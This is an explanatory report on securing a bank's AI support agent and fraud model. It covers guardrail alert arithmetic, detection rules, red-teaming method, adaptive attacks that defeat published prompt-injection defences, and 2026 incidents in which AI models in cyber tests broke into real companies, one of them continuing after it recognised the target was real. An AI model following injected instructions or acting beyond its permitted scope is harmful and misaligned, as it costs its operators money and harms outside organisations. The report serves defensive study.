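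The maintainers of OCSF and OpenTelemetry have begun working together, but the bank does not need to wait for them to finish. Its developers can record the agent's work in OpenTelemetry's format and convert the security fields to OCSF before sending them to the SIEM. They should confirm that the conversion keeps the conversation and tool-call IDs, because the rules below depend on them.

### The privacy cost of keeping prompts

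Advice on whether to log prompts conflicts. A catalogue of controls from RAND, an American research organisation, calls for tamper-evident logs of all inputs and outputs. OpenTelemetry says software should not record them by default, because they are large and often sensitive. Logging everything gives investigators more evidence but creates a second copy of everything customers tell the bank.

For live systems that handle sensitive data, OpenTelemetry recommends keeping the text in separate storage and putting only a reference to it in the span. This suits the split log described earlier, in which the SIEM holds the basic facts and an encrypted store holds the conversations. OpenTelemetry has not yet defined a common way to record the reference, so the bank will have to choose one.

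Suppose the agent handles 20,000 emails a day. Keeping every conversation for 30 days would put 600,000 in the store. The bank could instead keep everything for a week and then only the conversations in which the agent moved money or changed an account. If those are one in ten, the store would hold 186,000 conversations:

7 × 20,000 + 23 × 2,000 = 186,000

A thief who broke in would get less than a third as much. But the bank would lose the evidence if it learned after two weeks that the agent had been revealing internal rules in ordinary answers. That seems a fair trade-off for a support agent, though an agent with access to medical records or trading systems might justify a different one.

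Sampling is a worse way to save space. Engineers often keep a small share of spans, because a sample is enough to find slow software. If the bank kept one conversation in a hundred at random, it would have a 99% chance of losing the one with the dishonest receipt. OpenTelemetry says software that uploads prompts to separate storage should do so even when the span is not sampled.

### A million prompts a day

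The most obvious way to use this telemetry is to run a guardrail over every prompt and alert the SOC when it finds an attack. If attacks are rare, most of those alerts will be false, as they are in the SOC's ordinary queue. Let *p* be the share of prompts that are malicious, *d* the share of malicious prompts that the guardrail detects, and *f* the share of harmless prompts that it wrongly flags. The share of alerts that are real is

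*pd* / ( *pd* + (1 − *p*)*f* )

Suppose a large service receives 1,000,000 prompts a day, of which 100 are malicious. Its guardrail detects 99% of attacks and wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless prompts. It would raise 99 true alerts and about 5,000 false ones, so fewer than 2% of alerts would be real. At five minutes per alert, reviewing every alert would take 53 analysts a full eight-hour shift. For half of the alerts to be real, the guardrail could wrongly flag only about one harmless prompt in 10,000.

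A second signal raises the share of alerts that are real. Suppose 80% of malicious prompts come from a sender the service has never dealt with, compared with 10% of harmless ones. If the SOC investigates only flagged prompts from unfamiliar senders, it gets 79 true alerts and 500 false ones, so 14% are real. This assumes that harmless prompts from unfamiliar senders are no more likely to be flagged than other harmless prompts. But strangers may write more oddly than regular customers, and so be flagged more often. If 20% of the false alerts came from unfamiliar senders, there would be 1,000 false alerts and only 7% of alerts would be real.

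Watching an agent's actions can help more than watching its prompts, because most prompts don't lead to a dangerous action. Suppose 40 of the 100 malicious prompts make the agent attempt something harmful, and a rule on its actions catches 38 of those attempts. Another 20,000 prompts are harmless but lead the agent to send money or data, and the rule wrongly flags 0.1% of them, or 20.

| What raises the alert | True alerts | False alerts | Share that are real |
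|---|---|---|---|
| Text alone | 99 | 5,000 | 2% |
| Text and an unfamiliar sender | 79 | 500 | 14% |
| Actions alone | 38 | 20 | 66% |

Of the 62 malicious prompts the action rule misses, 60 achieved nothing and two did harm. The SOC also loses early warning from failed attempts, so the service should still log the guardrail's verdicts for the SOC to search during an investigation. A guardrail can also block prompts automatically, which takes no analyst time but turns away 5,000 harmless prompts a day.

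### How accurate are real guardrails?

The invented figure of 0.5% is close to some published measurements. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes filters that stop a model from giving dangerous information, such as instructions for making weapons. In Anthropic's tests, the filters cut the success rate of artificial jailbreak attempts from 86% to 4.4%, and would have refused an extra 0.38% of real traffic, or 3,800 prompts in a million. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports a refusal rate of 0.05%, or 500 in a million.

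These are the supplier's own results for a narrow class of forbidden content. Prompt injection is harder to recognise because the same words can be harmless in another message. In *InjecGuard*, Li and Liu (2024) collected 339 harmless prompts containing words common in injections, and the accuracy of leading detectors fell to around 60% on them. The prompts were deliberately difficult, so this doesn't estimate the error rate on ordinary mail, but a customer may well write "please ignore my previous email", which a detector could mistake for an injection.

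Detection rates can also overstate how well a guardrail works. A guardrail may catch 99% of a fixed set of known attacks but far fewer from someone who keeps rewording a prompt until it gets through. Before relying on a guardrail, the bank should measure how many false alerts it raises on a week of the bank's own mail and have the red team measure how many attacks it misses.

### A rule for refunds

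The bank's first rule for the agent could look for a refund that follows mail from outside the bank:

```
WHEN the agent asks the refund tool to pay out
IF   the agent has read outside mail or an attachment
     earlier in the same conversation
AND  the money would go to an account or card
     other than the one that paid
THEN hold the refund and alert the SOC
```

Without the last condition, the rule would flag almost every refund, because customers usually ask for refunds by email. If the agent issued 1,500 refunds a day, the SOC would get close to 1,500 alerts. Few refunds should go to a different account, perhaps a dozen a day for customers who have closed their old one. The rule would still flag the refund prompted by the dishonest receipt, however the shop worded its instruction.

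The rule uses the conversation ID because an attacker could easily beat a time limit, such as ten minutes, by instructing the agent to wait for the customer's next message. An attacker could also get text into the retrieval store, where the agent might read it weeks later in a conversation with no outside mail. The bank should therefore label text by its origin and keep the label when it stores a copy.

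A customer who persuades the agent to send an undeserved refund to their own card would not trigger this rule. A second rule could check each refund against the bank's record of the purchase and alert the SOC if the refund exceeds the purchase amount or if the bank has already refunded that purchase. It would be better still for the refund tool to refuse both kinds of payment, so that the SOC receives an alert about a blocked attempt instead of a loss.

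### A rule for extraction

Researchers first looked for extraction in the queries of individual customers. *PRADA* (Juuti, Szyller and colleagues, 2019) measured the distances between a customer's successive queries, which tended to follow a bell curve for ordinary queries but not for the artificial ones used in extraction. It detected every extraction attack known at the time without a false alarm. But it relied on attackers using unnatural queries, so an attacker with many realistic ones could evade it.

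*Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) proposed a related method for catching evasion by trial and error. It kept each user's past queries and looked for runs of very similar ones, such as a thief's repeated attempts at the same payment with slightly different amounts. *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure Against Black-box Attacks* (Feng, Hooda and colleagues, 2023) showed that attackers could learn how such a detector worked and make their queries different enough to avoid detection. This raised the attack success rate against recent detectors from almost 0% to almost 100% on several datasets.

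Large-scale extraction now also involves many accounts. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of copying abilities of its model Claude through distillation, a technique companies often use legitimately on their own models. Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, an average of about 670 per account. A busy programmer could exceed that number without attracting attention.

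A single prompt would not have been enough to detect the campaigns either. A typical prompt asked Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning in full. Anthropic says the pattern became clear when variations of that prompt arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. Some accounts shared payment methods and sent requests at coordinated times. One network of resellers ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation traffic with requests from unrelated customers.

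Anthropic gives a detailed account, but it competes with the companies it accuses and uses the case to argue for export controls. It gives no false-alarm rate and cannot know how many campaigns it missed. None of the three companies had responded publicly when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared. In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI made similar accusations against the three companies, and also against Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI, in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The agencies say the companies spread requests across several providers so that no single provider would see the whole campaign.

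In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that new methods had reduced the amount of data harvested by around 90 to 99%. This is encouraging but hard for outsiders to verify, because the amount Anthropic could detect would also have fallen if some campaigns had become better at hiding.

*Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (Help Net Security, 2026) summarises the warning signs listed in the agencies' advisory. They include round-the-clock use with no idle periods, new subscriptions that quickly reach their limits, and coordinated behaviour across accounts. The bank can adapt these for the scoring service it sells to shops. It can also check whether a shop's scores mostly correspond to real payments, as a real shop's should, which Anthropic has no way to do.

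```
GROUP customer keys that share a payment method,
      a network address or registration details
FOR   each group, over the last 30 days
IF    the group has requested more than 10,000 scores
AND   fewer than half of the scored payments match
      a payment the bank later processed
THEN  alert the SOC
```

Suppose a criminal registers 100 fake shops and has each submit 20 invented payments a day. Each shop requests only 600 scores in 30 days, but together they request 60,000, and none of the invented payments matches a real one. The rule detects the shops if the bank can link their accounts. A criminal who used a different card and address for each shop would avoid detection, at some expense. An honest shop might also trigger the rule by testing new software with invented orders, so an analyst should call the shop before cutting off its access.

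The rule would miss membership inference, which is another reason to send shops "approve" or "refer" instead of an exact score.

The bank's response to a suspicion should depend on how sure it is. The agencies suggest that AI companies vary their answers to suspected distillers, or quietly route their queries to a weaker model. If the bank altered its fraud scores in this way, an honest shop that it wrongly suspected might ship goods to a thief. In the statement that Willison quotes, Anthropic called its own use of invisible safeguards "the wrong tradeoff" and said that users should be able to see them. Lowering the query limit and asking for proof of identity would be safer first steps for the bank.

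### Drift

These rules look for particular attacks. The bank also needs to measure drift in the fraud model's inputs. Engineers often compare current inputs with those from a reference period. One common measure, the population stability index (PSI), sorts values into bands. If *qᵢ* is the share of payments in band *i* during the reference period and *pᵢ* is the current share,

PSI = Σ (*pᵢ* − *qᵢ*) ln( *pᵢ* / *qᵢ* )

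The index is zero if nothing has changed. By a widely used rule of thumb, a value below 0.1 means little change and a value above 0.25 means a large one. The thresholds are only a convention, and the result depends partly on how the engineers choose the bands. Suppose customers start their holiday shopping:

| Payment | Reference week | This week |
|---|---|---|
| Under £20 | 50% | 35% |
| £20 to £100 | 35% | 35% |
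| £100 to £500 | 12% | 20% |
| Over £500 | 3% | 10% |

The PSI is about 0.18, a moderate change with no attacker involved. The thief's seven purchases at the electronics shop would barely change the index among two million payments. A population-wide measure can therefore trigger an alert because of Christmas but fail to detect the attack.

The bank could calculate the index separately for each shop, but the index varies a lot by chance in small groups. If the bank monitored 5,000 shops and each had a 1% chance of a false alarm each night, it would get about 50 a night.

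Drift and attack can look alike because the index measures how far the inputs have moved but not who moved them or why. The same problem arises with the support agent. If the bank's app fails, thousands of customers may send nearly identical emails within an hour, as a coordinated attacker might.

The sources of a change are a better clue than its size. Suppose late-night payments at one shop rise by 400 in a week. If the extra payments come from 380 cards, the shop is probably holding a sale, but if they come from six, the SOC should investigate. An attacker with hundreds of stolen cards could imitate a sale, but the cards' owners would probably dispute the payments.

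Some changes don't appear in the inputs. If thieves start making the same kinds of purchase as honest customers, the mix of payments may stay the same while the model misses more fraud. The bank would find out only from customers' reports, which may take weeks. It should track the share of reported frauds that the model missed, by the date of the payment, and expect the most recent weeks to look better than they were.

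## How are machine learning systems red-teamed, and what do the results prove?

The bank still needs to know how many attacks its guardrail misses and whether a thief could get round its refund rule, which none has yet tried to do. It can test both by asking people it trusts to attack the agent first. A low success rate wouldn't prove that the defence is strong, because the attacks may have been weak.

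### Red teaming, penetration tests and benchmarks

In a penetration test, specialists search a computer system for flaws that would let an intruder in, such as a missing update or a guessable password. A red team starts with a particular adversary and goal, and may combine several flaws to reach that goal. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) draws a similar distinction from computer security, but people who test AI systems use "red teaming" much more loosely. Feffer and colleagues reviewed 104 research papers and found no agreement on what red teaming is, who should do it or what the attacker should be able to do.

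A benchmark scores models on a fixed set of test cases. This makes models easy to compare, but the benchmark measures only the harms its makers thought of. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, a Microsoft paper (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025), treats benchmarking and red teaming as separate jobs. Red teaming takes far more human effort, but it can uncover new kinds of harm and risks specific to one application. Those findings can then go into new benchmarks.

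At the bank, a penetration test might find that the server behind the refund tool is missing an update. A benchmark might show that the agent follows three of 200 published injections. A red team would try to make the bank pay £480 into an account the testers control, using a doctored receipt, a stolen staff password or both.

### An exercise from scope to retest

The exercise starts with a written scope. Feffer and colleagues list questions to settle beforehand, including which version of the model the testers will attack, which guardrails are in place and how much risk is acceptable. The bank's scope might cover the current version of the agent with its guardrail on, the mailbox, the retrieval store and the refund tool. If the scope left out the refund tool, the testers would learn what the agent writes but not whether it can lose the bank money.

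The next step is to define the attacker's goal. "Find problems with the agent" is too vague to grade, and testers with a vague brief and little time tend to repeat the easiest attacks that work. Bullwinkel and colleagues advise starting with the damage an attack could do and working backwards to how an attacker could cause it. The bank could set two goals: to get a refund paid to an account that did not make the purchase, and to get one customer's details included in a reply to another customer.

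The bank also has to decide how much access to give the testers. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three levels: access to the whole model, including its gradients; access to its outputs with scores attached; and access to its outputs alone. A thief who emails the bank has only the third. Giving testers more access can save time and show what would happen if details of the defences leaked. The paper recommends telling human testers about every defence in the system. A failed attack is then stronger evidence that the defences work, but when an attack succeeds, the report should record what help the testers had.

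The testers begin by writing a few emails by hand and changing them according to how the agent responds. Once an approach looks promising, software can send hundreds of variations. Microsoft's PyRIT, an open-source framework for red teams, supplies sets of prompts, converters that put a prompt into another form, strategies for attacks over several messages, and scorers that judge the answers. It can use one language model to vary a prompt and another to grade the result. Garak, an open-source scanner from Nvidia, works more like a benchmark. It sends a library of ready-made probes to a model, runs detectors over the answers and reports how often each probe succeeded. It suits routine checks after each update, while PyRIT suits a tester with a particular goal. With either tool, someone at the bank still has to define what counts as an undeserved refund.

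An attack is easiest to grade when its success has an effect outside the model. The bank can connect the refund tool to a dummy ledger and check whether any money moved. Judging text is harder. Bullwinkel and colleagues find that a language model can recognise hate speech well enough, but they use specialists to judge answers about medicine or cybersecurity. Nasr and colleagues warn that attackers can fool an automatic grader just as they fool other models, so they checked every successful attack by hand.

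A grader can also give credit for the wrong thing. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, reviewed transcripts of agents attempting Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles in which the agent must find hidden text. Three times, OpenAI's GPT-5 had found the solution online, so its score overstated its hacking skill. The bank's graders should read the transcripts of all the successes. They should also read some of the failures, because a broken test mailbox can make an attack appear to fail.

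The red-team report should let someone else repeat each attack. Microsoft's team records the system, the person the testers imitated, the techniques they used (labelled from ATT&CK and ATLAS where possible), the weakness and the impact. The testers may imitate an attacker or an ordinary customer who causes a failure by accident. The bank should also record the number of attempts and the time of each one, so that detection engineers can find the attack in the logs.

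Finally, the testers return to test the fix. Suppose the bank responds to a successful attack by adding the email's wording to the guardrail's list of blocked phrases. If the testers only repeated the same email, the fix would appear to work, but a reworded email might still get the money. They should also send ordinary refund requests to see whether the fix has broken anything. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) argues that red teaming is "merely a performative exercise" unless findings are tracked through to verified fixes.

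The same steps work for the fraud model. The goal might be to lower a payment's score from 0.86 to below the 0.80 threshold within 20 tries, using only changes a thief could make. The testers should use a copy of the model and keep their invented payments out of the nightly training data, because training on them could poison the live model.

### What Microsoft learned from 100 products

Microsoft set up its AI red team in 2018, and by October 2024 the team had tested more than 100 products in over 80 operations. Bullwinkel and colleagues draw eight lessons from this work. The first is to understand what a system can do and where people will use it. For example, a small model may be unable to read text in an unusual encoding, so attacking it with encoded instructions wastes time. The same model can do more damage summarising patients' records than helping someone write fiction.

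The team also found that testers rarely need gradients, because simple, handwritten attacks often worked as well as mathematical ones. This agrees with what Apruzzese and colleagues found among real attackers. The most effective attacks combined several weaknesses across a system. Language models amplify old security risks and add new ones. In one of the team's five case studies, the testers got into a video-processing service through an outdated component, without attacking a model. The service's developers then updated and isolated the component.

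Automation let the team test more widely, but people still had to choose the risks, design attacks on whole systems and judge answers in unfamiliar fields or cultures. Harmful content was common but hard to measure, partly because people disagree about what is harmful and partly because the same prompt can produce different answers. To test an image generator for gender bias, the team ran each prompt 50 times and labelled the results by hand.

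The other two lessons are that red teaming differs from benchmarking and that the work never ends. Since no defence is perfect, Bullwinkel and colleagues aim to use repeated rounds of attack and repair to make an attack cost more than the attacker would gain. Stealing one £50 refund from the bank would not be worth a week of a thief's skilled work, unless the same email then worked a thousand times.

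These lessons are useful advice on method from a team with unusually broad experience. They are weaker evidence that red teaming makes products safer, because the paper gives no attack success rates before and after fixes, and Microsoft is describing its own work.

### What an attack success rate measures

If testers make *n* attempts and *k* achieve their stated goal, the attack success rate is *k*/*n*. Two agents with the same rate can still differ greatly in how secure they are.

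A red-team report should give the success rate of each attack as well as the average, because two agents with the same average can have different weaknesses. Suppose testers write ten malicious emails and send each one ten times to two agents used by a bank. One email always works against the first agent and the other nine never do, while each email works once against the second agent. The attacks succeed 10% of the time against both. A thief who finds the email that works on the first agent can keep stealing until the bank blocks it, but blocking any one email would leave the second agent vulnerable to the other nine.

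As the earlier example of 35 emails showed, a low rate per attempt is little protection against a patient attacker. If each attempt has an independent chance *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If each malicious email independently has a 1% chance of compromising an agent (*p* = 0.01), an attacker who sends 100 emails (*n* = 100) has a 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%, chance of succeeding at least once.

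If none of the attempts succeeds, the rate may still be above zero. The bank can ask how high the true rate could be before a run of failures became implausible. With 95% confidence, the upper limit is the *p* for which

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

If all 300 attempted attacks fail, the upper limit on the attack success rate is about 1%. If the true rate were higher, the testers would have had less than a 5% chance of failing every time. To support a claim that fewer than one attempt in 10,000 succeeds, the bank would need about 30,000 attempts, all of them failures.

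Even that limit applies only to the kinds of attack the testers tried. The calculation treats the 300 attempts as a random sample of the attacks the agent will meet, but a thief does not choose attacks at random. If the testers sent ten emails 30 times each, the bank would know a good deal about how the agent responds to those emails but very little about how it would respond to any other.

### From 11% to 81%

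A US government experiment shows how much a new attack can change the result. In *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, first published in January 2025, CAISI (then called the US AI Safety Institute) tested an agent built on the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was among the models most resistant to known injections.

The tests used AgentDojo, a public framework that simulates an office workspace, a travel service, the messaging program Slack and a bank. In each test, the agent receives a legitimate task, such as summarising messages, and encounters data containing an instruction to do something harmful. The attack succeeds if the agent carries out the harmful task.

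The staff and testers from the UK AI Security Institute developed new attacks using a random selection of the legitimate tasks in the workspace. They then tried the attacks on workspace tasks they had set aside, so a high score could not come from tailoring an attack to the tasks used to develop it. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 11% for the strongest existing one. The new attacks also worked in the other three settings. Repeating the old attacks would have made the 11% estimate more precise, but it would not have shown that other attacks could succeed far more often.

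CAISI also repeated attacks that attempted five tasks, ranging from sending an innocuous email to stealing files. The average success rate was 57% after one attempt and 80% after 25. If every task had a 57% chance on each independent attempt, 25 attempts would have succeeded almost every time, so the 80% figure suggests that the tasks varied greatly in difficulty. Even 25 failures on a task would be compatible with a success rate of up to 11% per attempt. CAISI points out that a rare success can matter more than a common one if it exposes all of a user's files.

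The model is now old, so the 81% does not measure the rate for a current agent. Newer models can also be hijacked, however. About a year later, CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reported on a public contest in which over 400 people made more than 250,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 leading models. At least one attack succeeded against every model.

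That works out at roughly 19,000 attempts per model, so a single success could still mean a very low success rate. The comparison between models is more informative, because attack success rates differed sharply and the more capable models were not consistently safer. Attacks that beat the more robust models often worked on weaker ones too, but the reverse was rare. A bank choosing a supplier could reasonably ask for such results, and should not assume that the newest model is the hardest to hijack.

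Publishing every successful attack would let developers train their models to pass the test. Gray Swan, the security company that ran the contest, released only a small sample of the attacks and kept some data back for future evaluations. It plans to add new scenarios and models every quarter.

### Published defences against attackers who adapt

Nasr and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, applied the same idea to 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The original papers for most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero. The researchers suspected that the original tests were too easy because they used fixed lists of old attacks or general-purpose software that nobody had adapted to the defence.

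Their automated attacks work in a loop. Software proposes several attack texts, tries them, scores the results and uses the most promising to write the next batch. In one version, a language model suggests changes to the best attempts. In another, the attacking model is trained on the scores. The researchers also ran a contest with more than 500 human participants.

| Kind of defence | Example | Success of an adapted attack |
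|---|---|---|
| Wording the prompt to emphasise the real task | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Over 95% |
| Training the model on known attacks | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| Filtering the text with a separate detector | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Over 90% |
| | PIGuard | 71% |
| Running a hidden second check | MELON | 76%, or 95% with full knowledge of the defence |

AgentDojo's fixed attacks had succeeded as little as 1% of the time against the two defences based on wording and 2% against MetaSecAlign. Many of the texts that got past the detectors looked like ordinary office messages, so a detector strict enough to block them would also have blocked much legitimate mail.

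The rates measure success after a search, not the chance that a single email succeeds. The researchers gave their attacks a lot of computing power, and the attack on the detectors had access to each detector's confidence score, which the bank would not show a thief. They also used different tests for different defences, so the table does not show that PIGuard is the best. For most of the defences, though, the gap between the original and adapted results is too large for these details to explain.

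On a selected group of tests, hundreds of human participants together succeeded in every test, while one automated search program succeeded in 69%. This does not show that a single expert would beat the software, but it suggests that the bank should not rely on a scanner alone.

Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors worth having because they stop unsophisticated attacks and are easy to install. The bank's refund rule has the advantage of not depending on wording, but a thief might attack the refund tool or the account records instead.

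A successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but a failed one is harder to interpret. Nasr and colleagues say the most a test can do is "fail to prove that the defense is broken". How much evidence a failed attack provides depends on how skilled the testers were, how long they had and whether they adapted their attacks to the defence, so any report should include these details next to the success rate.

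### Is red teaming security theatre?

Feffer and colleagues argue that presenting red teaming as a cure for every risk verges on security theatre, meaning measures that reassure people without protecting them. They examined six exercises that AI companies and others had made public. The goals ranged from finding a specific national security threat to finding "harmful" behaviour in general. Some crowdworkers had only 30 to 50 minutes per task, while experts in two other cases worked for six or seven months. All six exercises found problems, but none led to a decision not to release the model. Specific harmful examples were published from only three, and outsiders often could not tell whether anyone had fixed the problems.

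The last point has more than one possible explanation. The developers may have fixed the worst problems, or they may never have intended to let the results delay a release. Feffer and colleagues acknowledge that six published exercises are a small, selective sample and that companies may do much more in private. They also found that in every case red teaming exposed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed, so they want red teaming to be better defined and combined with other tests.

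Some of the criticism applies less to a bank, because 69 of the 104 papers dealt only with harms whose definition people dispute, such as offensive speech, and not with errors nobody would dispute, such as sending £480 to the wrong account.

Majumdar and colleagues accept much of the criticism and attribute the problems to a narrow focus on models. They want red teams to examine the whole system at every stage, beginning with whether the organisation needs AI for the job. If the bank discovered that a simple form could handle most refunds, for example, that review would be more useful than testing another thousand prompts. But such a broad scope could bring back the vagueness that Feffer and colleagues criticise. Bullwinkel and colleagues argue more modestly that each round of attack and repair should make the system harder to attack, even though no round proves it safe.

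A red-team exercise has little practical value if a bad result changes nothing. Before the exercise, the bank could decide that any payment to the wrong account will block the agent's release, and name the person who can enforce that. Feffer and colleagues note that internal testers may hesitate to recommend blocking a product, while external testers often lack the power to do it. The bank could have the testers report to its head of security instead of to the manager waiting to launch the agent.

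### Rules of engagement after the 2026 test accidents

Rules of engagement state which systems the testers may attack, which methods they may use, when they must stop and whom to call if something goes wrong. In an ordinary exercise, a person who reaches an unfamiliar computer can ask a colleague whether they may attack it. In several tests in 2026, AI models carried out the attacks and continued into real organisations' systems.

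Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes the best-documented cases. Anthropic checked its old tests after OpenAI's models escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face. It found six runs, out of 141,006, in which Claude models had gained access to the systems of three organisations. The earliest incidents dated from April. Anthropic stopped its cyber tests on 23 July, the day its review began, and four days later notified the three organisations and Irregular, the outside testing company. The two organisations it managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions.

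The models were playing capture-the-flag, in which they break into a fictional company's computers to find a hidden piece of text. Their instructions said that they were in a simulation without internet access, but the test machines could reach the internet because Anthropic and Irregular had misunderstood each other about the setup. The instructions also set no limits on where to look. In one scenario, the fictional company shared its name with a real website, and in four runs the model targeted the real company when it had trouble reaching the simulated one.

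Meta confirmed a similar case on 5 August. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that the model broke into a real company whose website used the fictional target's name, and that Meta said Irregular had mistakenly left internet access on. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) distinguishes these configuration errors from the OpenAI case, in which an agent used an unknown flaw to reach the internet.

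Google followed with its own disclosure on 18 September, after a newspaper report. Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm* says that Google's Gemini model had entered three companies' systems in May, in one case because of a shared name. Google said it had seen no need to announce this because the model stopped in each case and the safety checks had worked as intended, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026). That description is too favourable, because the test led to break-ins at three outside companies. TelecomTalk's *Google Gemini Hacked Three Companies During a Cybersecurity Test* reports that Google did make sure the three companies knew.

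Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* attributes the name clash to human oversight. Irregular's staff usually check that an invented company name is unused, but they missed a little-known website. Irregular also says that the disclosures concern one underlying issue from a single test scenario and are "not materially separate incidents". The Record quotes Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, who objects that a shared cause does not make them a single incident. Anthropic's account supports him, since it describes three incidents in three different scenarios.

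Most of these errors have simple remedies, which the bank could write into its own rules:

| What went wrong | A rule for the bank's exercises |
|---|---|
| The test machines had internet access that nobody knew about | Try to reach the internet before every run, block all outside connections by default and alert the SOC to any attempt |
| An invented company shared a real company's name | Use web addresses ending in ".test", which nobody can register |
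| The instructions set no limits on where to look | List the permitted systems and order the tester or model to stop at anything else |
| The AI company and the outside tester had different ideas of the setup | Have both sign one description of the setup and check it together |
| Months passed before anyone noticed | Watch the exercise live and name someone who can stop it at once |

As with poisoned training data, spot checks of the transcripts would probably have missed the problem. With six bad runs in 141,006, a random sample of 300 would have had about a 1.3% chance of including one. Automated monitoring is also difficult, as Irregular explains, because the logs of a hacking test are full of attacks and an ordinary detector flags the legitimate ones too. If no connection should leave the test network, a rule about destinations avoids this difficulty because the SOC does not have to decide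 whether an action looks malicious.

Some tests need the internet because real attackers use it, and Irregular argues that blocking it can make a scenario unrealistic. For those tests, the bank could allow a short list of outside addresses whose owners have agreed to take part. Tests in the UK show the risk of leaving the limits unstated. eSecurity Planet's *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions* reports that the instructions placed no specific restrictions on how models from Anthropic and OpenAI could use the internet. Anthropic called these "deliberately permissive conditions" and said there was no evidence of an escape from a secure environment.

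Relying on the model to recognise a real target would be a poor safeguard. In Anthropic's three incidents, one model continued after recognising that the target was real, another suspected it was on the real internet but concluded it was still in a simulation, and the third stopped. Anthropic says the newest of the three behaved best, but cautions against drawing conclusions from three uncontrolled cases.

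Anthropic had also removed the classifiers and monitoring that normally protect its released models, to measure what the models could do without them. The bank may want to switch off the agent's guardrail during a test for the same reason. If it does, it should use a dummy ledger, invented customers and a mail server that delivers only to test mailboxes, so that a successful attack cannot send real money or mail to anyone.

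## What do responders do when a model or agent is compromised?

In a real attack, the malicious receipt gets the agent to send the bank's own money to the shop, and someone on the night shift has to decide whether to switch the agent off. *When the Playbook Breaks* (Meghnagi, Ciccarelli and colleagues, 2026) reports that most organisations now have an inventory of their AI systems and a policy on using them, but far fewer have decided what to do when an attacker compromises one.

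Responders usually prepare, detect the incident, contain it, remove the cause, restore the service and learn from what happened, in that order. NIST's guide to incident response, SP 800-61 revision 3 (2025), covers this work under headings from "govern" and "identify" to "respond" and "recover". The *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group, adds what machine learning requires at each stage. Preparation includes deciding who may release new weights (a model's learned parameters) and listing every dataset, model and prompt. Containment may mean swapping in an earlier model or slowing queries, and recovery may mean retraining.

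In CoSAI's sample division of duties, a machine learning engineer takes a model offline and the incident commander is accountable for the decision. At the bank, that engineer may be asleep, so the analyst on duty should be able to switch off the refund tool on their own. An hour without refunds does little harm. Restoring an older fraud model affects every card payment, so the analyst should call a data scientist first.

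### Evidence, and why a replay may fail

Investigators can often copy an infected laptop's disk and run the malware again in isolation. An agent may not repeat its mistake. A language model gives each possible next token *i* a score *zᵢ* and usually picks one at random, with probability

P(*i*) = e^(*zᵢ*/*T*) / Σⱼ e^(*zⱼ*/*T*)

A higher temperature makes a model more likely to choose unlikely tokens, so replaying an input may not reproduce a fault. Suppose an email makes the agent misdirect a refund one time in ten. An investigator who replays the email ten times has a 35% chance of seeing nothing wrong, and needs 29 replays for a 95% chance of seeing the fault. By then the supplier may have updated the model, or someone may have edited the retrieval store. CoSAI therefore wants organisations to keep the model's raw output, together with the instructions, prompts and settings that produced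 it.

Containment can destroy this evidence. For a model with a memory, CoSAI's suggested steps include resetting the memory and purging the conversation history, which may hold the only copy of the hostile instruction. The framework calls for forensic copies first, including copies of the weights and the state of the retrieval store. Copying takes time, though, and the bank may be losing money in the meantime. Switching off the refund tool stops the loss without erasing anything.

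Lowering the temperature is another of CoSAI's containment measures, but it only helps against errors the model was already unlikely to make. If the agent were choosing between two tokens, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 would cut a 10% chance of picking the wrong one to about 1%, but would raise a 60% chance to about 69%.

### Roll back, retrain or withdraw

Responders usually have to change the system around a compromised model or replace the model. Engineers can fix an ordinary program by correcting the faulty code, but a model's bad behaviour may be spread across millions of parameters, and nobody knows how to make a language model reliably separate instructions from data. CoSAI suggests using material from incidents in later training. That may stop a repeat of the same attack, but Nasr and colleagues found that an attacker who adapts can get past such training.

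Rolling back to the last clean version is the fastest way to replace a compromised model, if the bank knows which version that is, but it isn't always the cheapest. Suppose a thief has been poisoning the training data for three weeks, and the fraud this lets through at one electronics shop costs the bank £3,000 a night. Thieves attempt £500,000 of fraud a night across all shops. The current model stops 85% of it by value, but the last clean model stops only 83% because it hasn't seen the newest kinds of fraud. Rolling back would save the bank £3,000 a night at the shop but cost it an extra £10,000 a night elsewhere.

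The bank would do better to keep the current model for a few days, have staff review late-night payments at that shop, and retrain. This works only if investigators know which shops the poisoning affects. If they have found one but can't rule out fifty, rolling back is the safer choice.

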